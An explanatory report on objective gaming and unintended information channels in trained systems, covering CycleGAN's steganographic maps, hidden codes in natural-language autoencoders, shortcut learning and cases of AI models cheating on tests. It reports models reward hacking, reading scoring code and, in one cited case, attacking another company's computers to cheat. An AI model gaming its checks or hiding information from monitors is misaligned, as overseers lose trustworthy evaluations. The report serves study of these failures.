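# Learned data exfiltration and objective gaming in trained models: the reported cases, and why proxies miss what designers intend

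## What is scored and what is wanted

Objective gaming occurs when a trained computer system scores well in a way that does not serve its designers' purpose. Designers cannot directly give a program a goal such as cleaning a floor or repairing software, so they choose something measurable that usually goes along with the goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until the measurement is high. This often produces the program they wanted, but sometimes it produces a different one that scores just as well or better. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts a well-known early case in which a boat in a racing game went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the course. By July 2026, the cases included AI models that attacked another company's computers, apparently to cheat on a test, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero,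 2026).

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that training optimises in its place. In Rogero's examples, user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output) is a proxy for working code.

### How a score shapes a network

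A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters; a large language model has billions of them. Training repeats a short cycle. The network takes an input and computes an output. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, assigns the output a score. The training software then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would have improved the score or worsened it, and moves the parameter a little in the better direction. Where the score is an error that training should reduce, its name is the *loss*, $L$, and the step for a parameter $\theta$ is

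$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\partial L / \partial \theta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. With a slope of 3 and $\eta = 0.01$, the parameter falls by 0.03. The cycle then repeats, perhaps millions of times.

The designer's purpose is not part of the loss formula. It affects training only through choices the designer made beforehand, such as the examples, the grader and the network's architecture. If two networks reach the same loss, the training procedure does not favor either one, even if only one does what the designer intended.

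In *supervised learning*, the data come with correct answers, or labels, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. For example, a network can learn to sort photographs into cats and dogs from photographs that people have already sorted.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of copying correct answers. The system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a computer terminal. Its *policy* is the rule that maps its observations to its actions, and in the cases here that rule is a network. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from the first action to the final score. Training makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. Because the agent produces its own attempts, it can find a way to score highly that no person has thought of.

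Evolutionary search can work without slopes. The software copies a population of candidate designs, alters the copies at random, keeps those that do best on a *fitness function*, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls, so the search breeds from the controllers that travelled farthest. The paper collects anecdotes from researchers in the field, and one of its four categories covers fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended.

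Developers typically train modern language models with supervised learning on large amounts of text, then with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of grader used in the second stage. A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. It reduces many people's varied standards to a single number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can count for more than it should. An AI judge has its own blind spots. An automatic checker, such as a unit test, looks only at the final answer, so it gives a lucky guess the same mark as sound reasoning, even though it seems safer than the other two.

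### A cleaning robot with a camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans an office. In a version with invented numbers, ten patches of dirt lie on the floor at the start of a shift, and the designer wants them gone. At the end, the robot's own camera takes a picture. The score is 10, minus 1 for each patch visible in the picture, minus 0.1 for each minute of work, because charging the battery costs money.

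| Policy | Minutes of work | Patches visible at the end | Score | Patches actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 40 | 1 | 5.0 | 9 |
| Cover the dirt with mats | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Block the camera | 1 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |

Cleaning, the only policy useful to the office, gets the lowest score. Without the penalty for working time, it would still score lowest, with 9 against 10 for each of the other two policies, because one stubborn stain remains. If the robot removed that stain too, cleaning would only tie. Even then, trial-and-error learning is more likely to find a trick that takes one minute than a policy that requires forty minutes of competent mopping.

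The score works for robots that can only mop. If one works for 20 minutes and removes five patches, it scores 3; if another works for 40 minutes and removes nine, it scores 5. The score ranks them correctly, and a designer who had only ever watched robots mop would have good evidence that it works. It can fail when the available policies include some that change the picture without changing the floor. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective, as happens in the table. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the resulting failure, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

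Covering the dirt and blocking the camera are both *objective gaming*. This is usually called *reward hacking* when the system learned by reinforcement, and many writers use "specification gaming" for much the same thing. "Objective gaming" is useful as the broader term because, as Rogero points out, the problem can occur wherever one measure stands in for another, even without reinforcement learning.

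A surprising solution is not necessarily gaming. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move helped it win, which was both what it had trained for and what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues put this move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and gaming at the other, and concede that they have no objective way to draw the line between them. They also observe that gaming is a good sign if the only question is whether a learning algorithm works, since the algorithm has found a way to do exactly what the reward specified. The fault lies in the specification, and a better algorithm can make matters worse by finding an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

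For any reported case, then, it helps to ask:

- What did the grader score?
- What did the designer want?
- Which route to the score did the set-up leave open?

The robot is scored on its camera's picture, minus working time, while its designer wants a clean floor. The robot can also raise its score by changing what the camera sees. Such a route is usually the hardest part to identify in advance, because it tends to rest on an assumption that nobody stated. Here the designer assumed that the picture changes only when the floor does. Krakovna and colleagues think such assumptions are mostly details that never occurred to the designer. Amodei and colleagues had similarly argued against blaming each bad objective on one person's carelessness, since the same causes recur. Two of the causes they list apply to the robot. It can observe only part of the state it is supposed to bring about, and its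 reward depends on a physical device within its reach.

### From monetary targets to reward hacking

The general observation comes from economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. Each chose a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income, and hoped to control inflation through it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen were the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The conference's host, the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart describes the remark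 as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. AI theorists had separately studied *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that computes its reward. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues generalised that idea under the name "reward hacking", to cover any easy solution that formally maximises an objective while defeating the designer's intent. They listed Goodhart's law among the sources of reward hacking. They suggested that an office robot's success might ordinarily be proportional to the bleach it uses, but that a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

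### Shortcuts and unintended channels

A system can also miss the intended goal without interfering with its grader. A *shortcut* is a feature or method that works on the training data or the test but is not the ability the designer wanted. In a deliberately simple demonstration from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing on pictures where position no longer indicated the shape.

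At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours shape, the rule people assume, so the network could not infer which rule the researchers intended. The network's layout also mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

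Some of the stranger cases involve an *unintended channel*, a path by which information reaches a place the designer assumed it could not reach. Suppose one network writes a caption for a photograph, a second network redraws the photograph from the caption alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate copy. The designer assumes the caption can carry only a rough description, but odd spellings and spacing can also encode numbers. If the spacing comes to encode pixel colours, the copies become more accurate and training strengthens the code.

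*Learned exfiltration* is the movement of information across such a boundary because doing so raised the score or, given the system's behaviour, could be expected to. In computer security "exfiltration" means the theft of data, and the word can still suggest that here, but this report uses it only to describe where the information went, without implying a wish to steal. The two captioning networks have no notion of a boundary or an owner. Whether a more capable system knew it was crossing a boundary is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

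### Habits from training and exploits found during a test

When an agent games its objective during training, the high score changes its parameters, and the tendency carries over into later attempts. A test normally doesn't change the parameters. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluator METR describes AI models cheating on its programming tasks. It notes in a footnote that the models receive no reward for their scores on these tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence of a habit that was rewarded in training and then spread to similar tasks. On one task, the agent often wrongly assumed that the set-up contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR still counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour.

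The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues for separate names for two phenomena. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that learns to flatter because its reward model favours flattery has exploited a training reward without cheating on any stated task. Conversely, training a model on documents about reward hacking can lead it to cheat, even though no reward ever favoured cheating. The essay's author therefore doubts that METR's results establish where the cheating came from. Sound training might have taught the models to persist at difficult tasks, and this persistence might have led them to cheat once honest attempts failed. METR's explanation is plausible, because its tests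 probably resemble the environments in which developers train their models, but test results alone cannot decide between the two explanations.

The systems have also changed. As METR notes, the boat-racing program had no general concept of a race, so it could not have recognized that it was failing to do what was intended. A modern language model can often describe what its user intended and still do something else. It can also read the scoring code during a task and work out an exploit it never encountered in training. The remedies therefore differ, because repairing a faulty training reward stops it from reinforcing a cheat further but does not remove cheating with another cause.

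## An image translator that hid its input in its output

CycleGAN is a program that learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a photograph into an imitation of a Monet. In 2017 three researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs. The rebuilt photographs contained details that nobody could see on the maps. CycleGAN had learned to store these details in the maps as faint variations of colour.

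### Two generators and a round trip

The obvious way to train such a translator is with pairs, each a photograph and a map of the same place, but for many tasks such pairs are expensive or do not exist. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, which trains on a set of photographs and a set of maps without being told which map matches which photograph.

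Four networks train together. The generator $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map $Fx$, and the generator $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph $Gy$. The other two networks are *discriminators*, one for maps and one for photographs, which estimate whether a picture is real or generated. The discriminators train to tell the difference and the generators train to make them misclassify pictures, so the generated maps come to look like real ones. Networks trained this way are called generative adversarial networks, hence the "GAN" in the name.

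A realistic map can still be the wrong map. The training pictures came from in and around New York City, and $F$ could satisfy its discriminator by answering a photograph of Brooklyn with a convincing map of Queens. To tie each output to its input, Zhu and colleagues added a *cycle consistency loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \|GFx - x\| + \|FGy - y\|$$

Here $GFx$ is the photograph that $G$ rebuilds from $F$'s map, and the double bars add up the differences between two pictures over all their colour values. $\|GFx - x\|$ is small when converting a photograph to a map and back nearly reproduces the photograph, and $\|FGy - y\|$ is small when converting a map to a photograph and back nearly reproduces the map. Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence. They multiplied the cycle terms by 10 and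 added them to the discriminators' terms to get the total loss.

Zhu and colleagues showed people a real picture and a generated one, and they mistook the generated one for the real one in about a quarter of trials. Other methods that trained without paired images almost never fooled anyone. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that the rebuilt pictures were often close to the originals, even for aerial photographs and maps, where the photographs vary far more than the maps. They did not explain how this was possible.

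### Why a correct map cannot score perfectly

A street map leaves things out. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are photographs of the same streets, except that one large roof is white in $x_1$ and dark in $x_2$. A correct translator gives both the same map, $y$. Since $G$ is a fixed calculation, it returns a single photograph for that map, and the triangle inequality sets a floor under the two errors:

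$$\|Gy - x_1\| + \|Gy - x_2\| \;\ge\; \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

Suppose, for illustration, that colour values run from 0 to 1 and the roof covers 1,000 of them, each 0.9 in the white version and 0.1 in the dark one. The photographs then differ by 800 in total, so the average error is at least 400 whatever roof $G$ produces. But if $F$ makes one spot on the first map lighter by 1/256, and $G$ produces a white roof whenever that spot is lighter, both errors can fall to zero. No human reader would notice the change, and the discriminator probably wouldn't detect it either.

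Aerial photographs differ in roof colours, trees and shadows that street maps do not record, so several photographs can match the same map. Zhu and colleagues had instead assumed that the two generators should be exact inverses, with each photograph matching one map and each map one photograph. The half of the loss that starts from a map can still be minimised, because $G$ can invent roofs and trees as long as $F$ leaves them out again. The half that starts from a photograph requires $G$ to recover details that an ordinary map lacks, so it can approach zero only if $F$ puts more information into the map than a map should contain.

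### Dots on a roof

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 passes through the data. They then tested it on new photographs, one of which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the photograph that CycleGAN rebuilt from this map had every dot in its place. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of pictures. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, its empty areas showed a fine texture that real maps lack.

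To find out where the information was, they disturbed the maps and measured the damage to the photographs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(Fx + z) - GFx\|_1$$

In this formula, $z$ is random noise and $V$ is the average change it causes in the rebuilt photograph, which they estimated from 50 photographs. $V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a typical size of 3/256, or three steps on the 256-step colour scale of an ordinary image file, which is too small to see on a map. Saving the map as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards faint detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

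Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did little harm, and $V$ dropped to its minimum once the noise was smooth over about two pixels. The streets and parks on a map are also broad patterns, so $G$ seems to have drawn most of its information about the photograph from the faint texture. Someone who compared only the original photograph with the reconstructed one would have concluded that the map was excellent.

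Another experiment tested how the code worked. The researchers edited a tree onto a grass field in one photograph, in two different places, which gave them two altered photographs, $x'$ and $x''$. They recorded how each tree changed the generated map, $\Delta' = Fx' - Fx$ and $\Delta'' = Fx'' - Fx$, and added both changes to the original map. $G$ then produced a photograph with both trees and no stray marks. This is what one would expect if the changes are small enough for $G$ to respond linearly:

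$$G(Fx + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx GFx + dG\,\Delta' + dG\,\Delta''$$

Here $dG$ is the slope of $G$'s output with respect to its input. In a linear system, the effects of separate changes add up, and halving a change halves its effect. Chu and colleagues scaled each change up and down and found that the response was roughly proportional.

The effect of a given pattern depends on the map around it. When the researchers added the change that encoded one tree to the map of a different photograph, it did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes left marks. The change also spread over the original map well beyond the tree's position, although the tree still appeared when the researchers masked the distant pixels.

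### Training as an attack with the target's help

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, carefully computed change that makes a network produce a very different output. Chu and colleagues built some for $G$. They picked a target photograph $x^*$, started from an unrelated map, and adjusted its pixels step by step to solve

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|Gy - x^*\|$$

Almost any map could be the starting point. The finished map looked the same as the original, and $G$ turned it into the chosen photograph.

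This search has nearly the same form as the cycle loss $\|GFx - x\|$. The search adjusts the pixels of one map, whereas training adjusts the parameters of a network that draws maps. For a parameter $\theta$ of $F$, the slope that guides training is a product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial (GFx)} \cdot \frac{\partial (GFx)}{\partial (Fx)} \cdot \frac{\partial (Fx)}{\partial \theta}$$

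The middle factor measures how a slight change in each pixel of the map would change $G$'s photograph. Each training step therefore moves $F$ towards the small changes to the map that most improve the rebuilt photograph. The cycle loss falls by the same amount whether $F$ draws a missing building on the map or adds an invisible texture that has the same effect on $G$'s photograph.

Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on $G$. Unlike in an ordinary attack, the target also changes. $G$ trains on the same loss, and becoming more sensitive to $F$'s texture lowers that loss, so training $G$ makes the attack easier. Consistent with this, they found that the change needed to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on. This sensitivity also made CycleGAN easy for an outsider to attack. Earlier researchers who tried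 the same attack on variational autoencoders, another kind of image generator, needed noticeable changes to the input.

### How much a map can carry

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or $256 \times 256 \times 3 = 196{,}608$ values. Hiding one bit in the last binary digit of each value stores 24,576 bytes, or 24 kilobytes, and changes no value by more than one step in 256. The uncompressed photograph uses eight bits per value, or 192 kilobytes, so the hidden space is an eighth of its size. Ordinary image compression can shrink many photographs by this much with little visible damage.

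This is an estimate of how much CycleGAN could have stored, and nobody measured how many bits it did store. The tree experiment suggests that it did not write one bit per value, since it spread a single object over many pixels. It may also have used more than one colour step, since it took noise of about three steps to do nearly the maximum damage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising solutions, describes the hidden signal as a full-resolution blueprint of the photograph, and the estimate shows that there was room for something close to that.

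### What "hiding" means here

Steganography, the word in the 2017 paper's title, is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain it with the standard story of two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who may exchange letters that a warden reads. They want Alice to be able to send a message without the warden suspecting that it exists.

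In CycleGAN, $F$ has Alice's role and $G$ has Bob's. The discriminator comes closest to the warden, but it only judges whether a map looks real and doesn't search for messages. The researchers have no role, because the loss doesn't depend on what a person can see. Chu and colleagues put "hide" and "cheat" in quotation marks.

The signal is faint because the cycle loss rewards keeping enough information to rebuild the photograph, while the discriminators penalize visible traces of it. Without the discriminators, $F$ could output the photograph unchanged instead of a map, and $G$ could pass it back, giving a cycle loss of zero with nothing hidden. When Zhu and colleagues trained a version on street scenes with the cycle loss alone, its outputs did not resemble the kind of picture they wanted. With the discriminators, training favors a trace too faint for them to detect, which is also hidden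 from people as a by-product.

The use of fine detail doesn't point to a motive either, because a network can end up hiding information in much the same place whether or not anyone intended secrecy. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) analyses 11 networks that developers trained to conceal one picture inside another, and most of these also favour the middle and high frequencies, meaning the finer detail.

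### Remedies and their measured effects

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's red, green and blue to hold the surplus information. $F$ could store roof colours and trees there without changing the visible map. They proposed this for future work and reported no test of it.

Later remedies try to destroy the signal. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, first showed how misleading the round trip can be. They trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving game into diagrams that colour each pixel by type of object. In one frame it labelled a car as part building and part tree, and then rebuilt the car perfectly. They tried two defences:

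- **Noise.** During training they add random noise to the generated picture before the other generator receives it, so a very faint code no longer lowers the loss.
- **A guessing discriminator.** An extra discriminator receives an original and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is which. An ordinary discriminator has a harder job, since it never sees a real and a generated version of the same content.

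To measure reliance on the hidden signal, they removed faint variations from the generated diagram by replacing every colour with the nearest one that real diagrams use. They then recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. On the game frames the increase was 27.4 for plain CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the guessing discriminator. On aerial photographs and maps the figures were 21.8, 12.3 and 7.5. The translations improved much less. Accuracy on the game frames rose from 0.226 to 0.240 with noise and 0.237 with the guessing discriminator, while a system trained on matched pairs reached 0.404. Chu and colleagues had hoped that blocking the hidden route might force the networks to learn more meaningful translations, but on this evidence it helps only slightly.

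Part of the gain on the game frames may come from the lower weight given to the cycle loss in the defended versions. The noise test on maps is a fairer comparison because Bashkirova and colleagues left the loss weights unchanged there. Accuracy in that test rose from 0.233 to 0.242.

Adding noise to the maps reduces the amount of information they can hide but does not eliminate it. The standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise gives a maximum of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + s^2/n^2)$ bits per value, where $s$ is the typical size of the signal and $n$ is the typical size of the noise. Bashkirova and colleagues used noise of about 8 colour steps. A hidden signal of 3 steps could then carry up to about 0.09 bits per value, or 2.3 kilobytes in a 256 by 256 picture. This is roughly a tenth of the earlier estimate but still enough to hide a good deal of detail.

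One of their results suggests that missing information isn't the full explanation. They trained CycleGAN to translate between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, where each picture has exactly one correct counterpart. A correct translator could in principle reach zero loss, yet the reconstructions were again very sensitive to faint noise, and training with noise reduced that sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1. A hidden signal can apparently develop even without the mismatch between pictures that makes it necessary for a perfect score, perhaps because it is easier to learn than the translation.

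Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, wanted to remove the hidden signal because it could spoil training data for a network that finds cell nuclei in microscope images. To avoid paying experts to mark the nuclei, their method draws random ellipses as a mask, uses CycleGAN to turn the mask into a realistic microscope image, and trains the network on the resulting pairs. In a severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, but the generator that turns images back into masks recovered almost the entire mask from it. Training on such pairs would teach the network to mark nuclei where the image has none.

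Their remedy rewrites an image as a sum of waves from broad to fine, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. They delete the finest half of the waves before the image reaches the second generator, but the discriminator still receives the unfiltered image. They then tested the nucleus finders on real images from a varied collection and a more uniform one. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which combine precision (the share of reported nuclei that are real) and recall (the share of real nuclei found). A match required an overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) of at least 0.5 or 0.75.

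| Source of training images | Varied, 0.5 | Varied, 0.75 | Uniform, 0.5 | Uniform, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 | 92.1 | 77.3 |
| With low-pass filter | 74.0 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| With denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| With added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 | 79.1 | 61.1 |

The filter helped most on the varied images under the strict standard. Under the looser standard, a denoising network from earlier work did about as well. The filter's gain there came entirely from precision, which rose from 74.3 to 94.0 while recall fell slightly. The scores for added noise varied so much over three runs that their averages mean little. Utz and colleagues think the uniform images showed smaller differences because simpler images lead to less hidden information.

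Even with the filter, the generated images did not match the original masks. The first generator still left out nuclei, but the second generator now left them out of the mask it recovered, so the recovered mask matched what the image showed. This match was enough for Utz and colleagues, because they trained the nucleus finder on the recovered masks.

### The same loop with text in the middle

Researchers now use a similar round trip to study language models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward depends on how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals.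 People want the description to explain the model's internal state, but the reconstruction objective does not require it to be true or even readable.

In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. In response, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary written summaries, then penalised descriptions that drifted too far from that starting point. To check whether the descriptions still contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training, so the researchers found little evidence of steganography. They still think enough optimisation pressure would probably produce it eventually.

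Paraphrasing may not remove a code made of false statements, because a false statement stays false when it is reworded or translated. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small models, using artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose true content he knew exactly. In all five standard training runs, the describing network made false statements that the rebuilding network relied on. One such code used statements about a detail that the model under study had not yet read. Dingeto then replaced the rebuilding network with one that had trained separately. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect. The false wording therefore worked as a private convention between two networks that had trained together, like $F$'s texture and $G$'s response to it. Dingeto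 explicitly attributes no intention to the networks. In a larger, publicly released system, he found a different weakness. The descriptions conveyed the gist of a text, but the reconstruction depended on few of their specific claims.

A reconstruction score can also rise while the output becomes less useful, even without a hidden code. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested what an auditor could learn from the descriptions during 12 training runs. Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem or when a passage of prose was written, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that facts of little use for rebuilding the activation were replaced by facts that helped more. They also point out that a description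 could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text word for word.

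## Image networks that learned from accidental clues

CycleGAN wrote information into its own output. Other image networks have scored well by using information that their designers hadn't noticed in the pictures or in the training software.

### Colour fringes from a camera lens

Labelled photographs are expensive, so researchers often start by training a network on a *pretext task*, an exercise that needs no labels. The exercise is useless in itself, but a network that does it well should have learned to recognise things, and researchers can then retrain it for a real task with fewer labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. This is easy for someone who recognises a cat's eye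 and ear, so the researchers hoped the network would learn to recognise objects and their parts.

A line or texture that continues from one patch to the next reveals their relative position, so the researchers left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels. They did not anticipate chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture towards the centre. Edges then have faint green and magenta fringes that vary with their place in the frame. A network can use these fringes to work out where each patch was in the frame, and therefore how the two patches were positioned relative to each other.

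The researchers found the problem when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar. It matched some patches with others from the same place in different photographs, whatever they showed. To check this, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

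One remedy removes the green–magenta part of every colour. If $p$ is a pixel's red, green and blue values and $a = (-1, 2, -1)$, the new pixel is

$$p' = p - \frac{p \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a$$

For a greenish pixel $(100, 160, 100)$, $p \cdot a = 120$ and $a \cdot a = 6$, so the formula subtracts $20a$ and leaves $(120, 120, 120)$, which is grey. Applying the formula to the images raised the error in predicting coordinates to 0.321. Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Replacing two of the three colour channels with noise worked about as well as the formula. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later proposed a gentler treatment, which blurs the colour but keeps the brightness sharp.

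The exercise did teach the networks something useful when the colours were treated. After retraining to find objects in photographs, the networks from the two remedies scored 45.7 and 46.3 on a standard test, compared with 39.8 for the same design without the exercise.

### Answers leaking through a batch

Training software usually processes examples in groups, called batches. *Batch normalisation* keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. For each quantity that the network computes, it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the batch and replaces each example's value $x_i$ with

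$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a batch has three examples with the values 2, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so normalization turns the 2 into −1.22. If the third value is 12 instead of 6, the 2 becomes −0.93. Each normalized value therefore contains information about the other examples in its batch.

This trace spoiled a pretext task in He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. Their method, MoCo, makes two versions of a photograph with different random crops and colours. One network turns the first version into a list of numbers $q$, called the query, and another turns the second version into a matching key $k_+$. The query must pick out its own key from among many keys $k_i$ that belong to other photographs:

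$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+ / \tau)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \tau)}$$

The product $q \cdot k$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the query is much more similar to its own key than to the other keys. To make the loss small, the network should have to learn what stays the same when someone crops and recolours a picture, such as the objects in it.

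In their main set-up, He and colleagues trained on 256 photographs at a time, spread over eight processors, and each processor normalised its own 32 together. Without a precaution, a query and its key would be normalised with the same 31 other photographs, while the wrong keys, which came from earlier batches, would have been normalised with different ones. A network could then identify the right key from traces of its batch, regardless of what the photograph showed.

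As a precaution, He and colleagues shuffled the photographs among the processors before computing the keys and restored the order afterwards, so that a query and its key were processed alongside different photographs. When they trained without shuffling, accuracy on the matching exercise quickly passed 99.9%, but results soon got worse on a separate check of whether the network's encodings could sort photographs into categories. They offer the leak only as a possible explanation, but the effect of shuffling is good evidence for it, because shuffling changes little except which photographs share a processor. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies, such as computing the mean and standard deviation over all processors together.

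### Droplets in generated faces

StyleGAN generates pictures, such as portraits of people who do not exist. Like CycleGAN, it trains against a discriminator. Many of its pictures contained blobs that looked like drops of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found a droplet in the generator's intermediate results for nearly every picture, even where the finished picture showed none. This puzzled them because the discriminator should have learned to detect such a regular blemish.

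Karras and colleagues traced the droplets to a normalisation step. The generator builds a picture from many grids of numbers, called feature maps, and the step rescales each map to a standard mean and spread. This erases information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. They suggest that the droplet is a way of getting this information through, because the size of one very large value can set the level of the rest of the map. Suppose a map has 64 by 64, or 4,096, values, nearly all close to 1 or −1. If a single value rises to 192, the standard deviation goes from 1 to about 3.2, and normalisation shrinks the rest of the map to about a third of its former strength.

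Two observations support this explanation. The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation step, and in perhaps one picture in a thousand the droplet failed to form, which left the picture severely distorted.

The researchers wanted to keep some control over the strength of the maps, so they replaced the step with one they call demodulation. It divides each weight $w'$ in a layer by the spread that the layer's weights would be expected to produce:

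$$w'' = \frac{w'}{\sqrt{\sum w'^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The sum runs over the weights that feed one output map, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A spike in the map doesn't affect this divisor, so it can no longer change the level of the rest of the map. The droplets went away, but FID, a standard quality score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, barely changed. Lower is better, and for faces it went from 4.40 to 4.39.

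StyleGAN clearly had an unintended channel, because information about signal strength got past a step that should have removed it. Whether this was objective gaming is doubtful, because training rewarded realistic pictures, which the designers also wanted, and the droplet seems to have compensated for a flaw in their design.

### X-rays that identified their hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or from both. They tested the networks on new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a neural network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which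 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | Tested on both together | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on combined images from the two hospitals it was trained on, but only 0.805 on one and 0.733 on the other when they were tested separately. Its score fell to 0.815 on images from Indiana.

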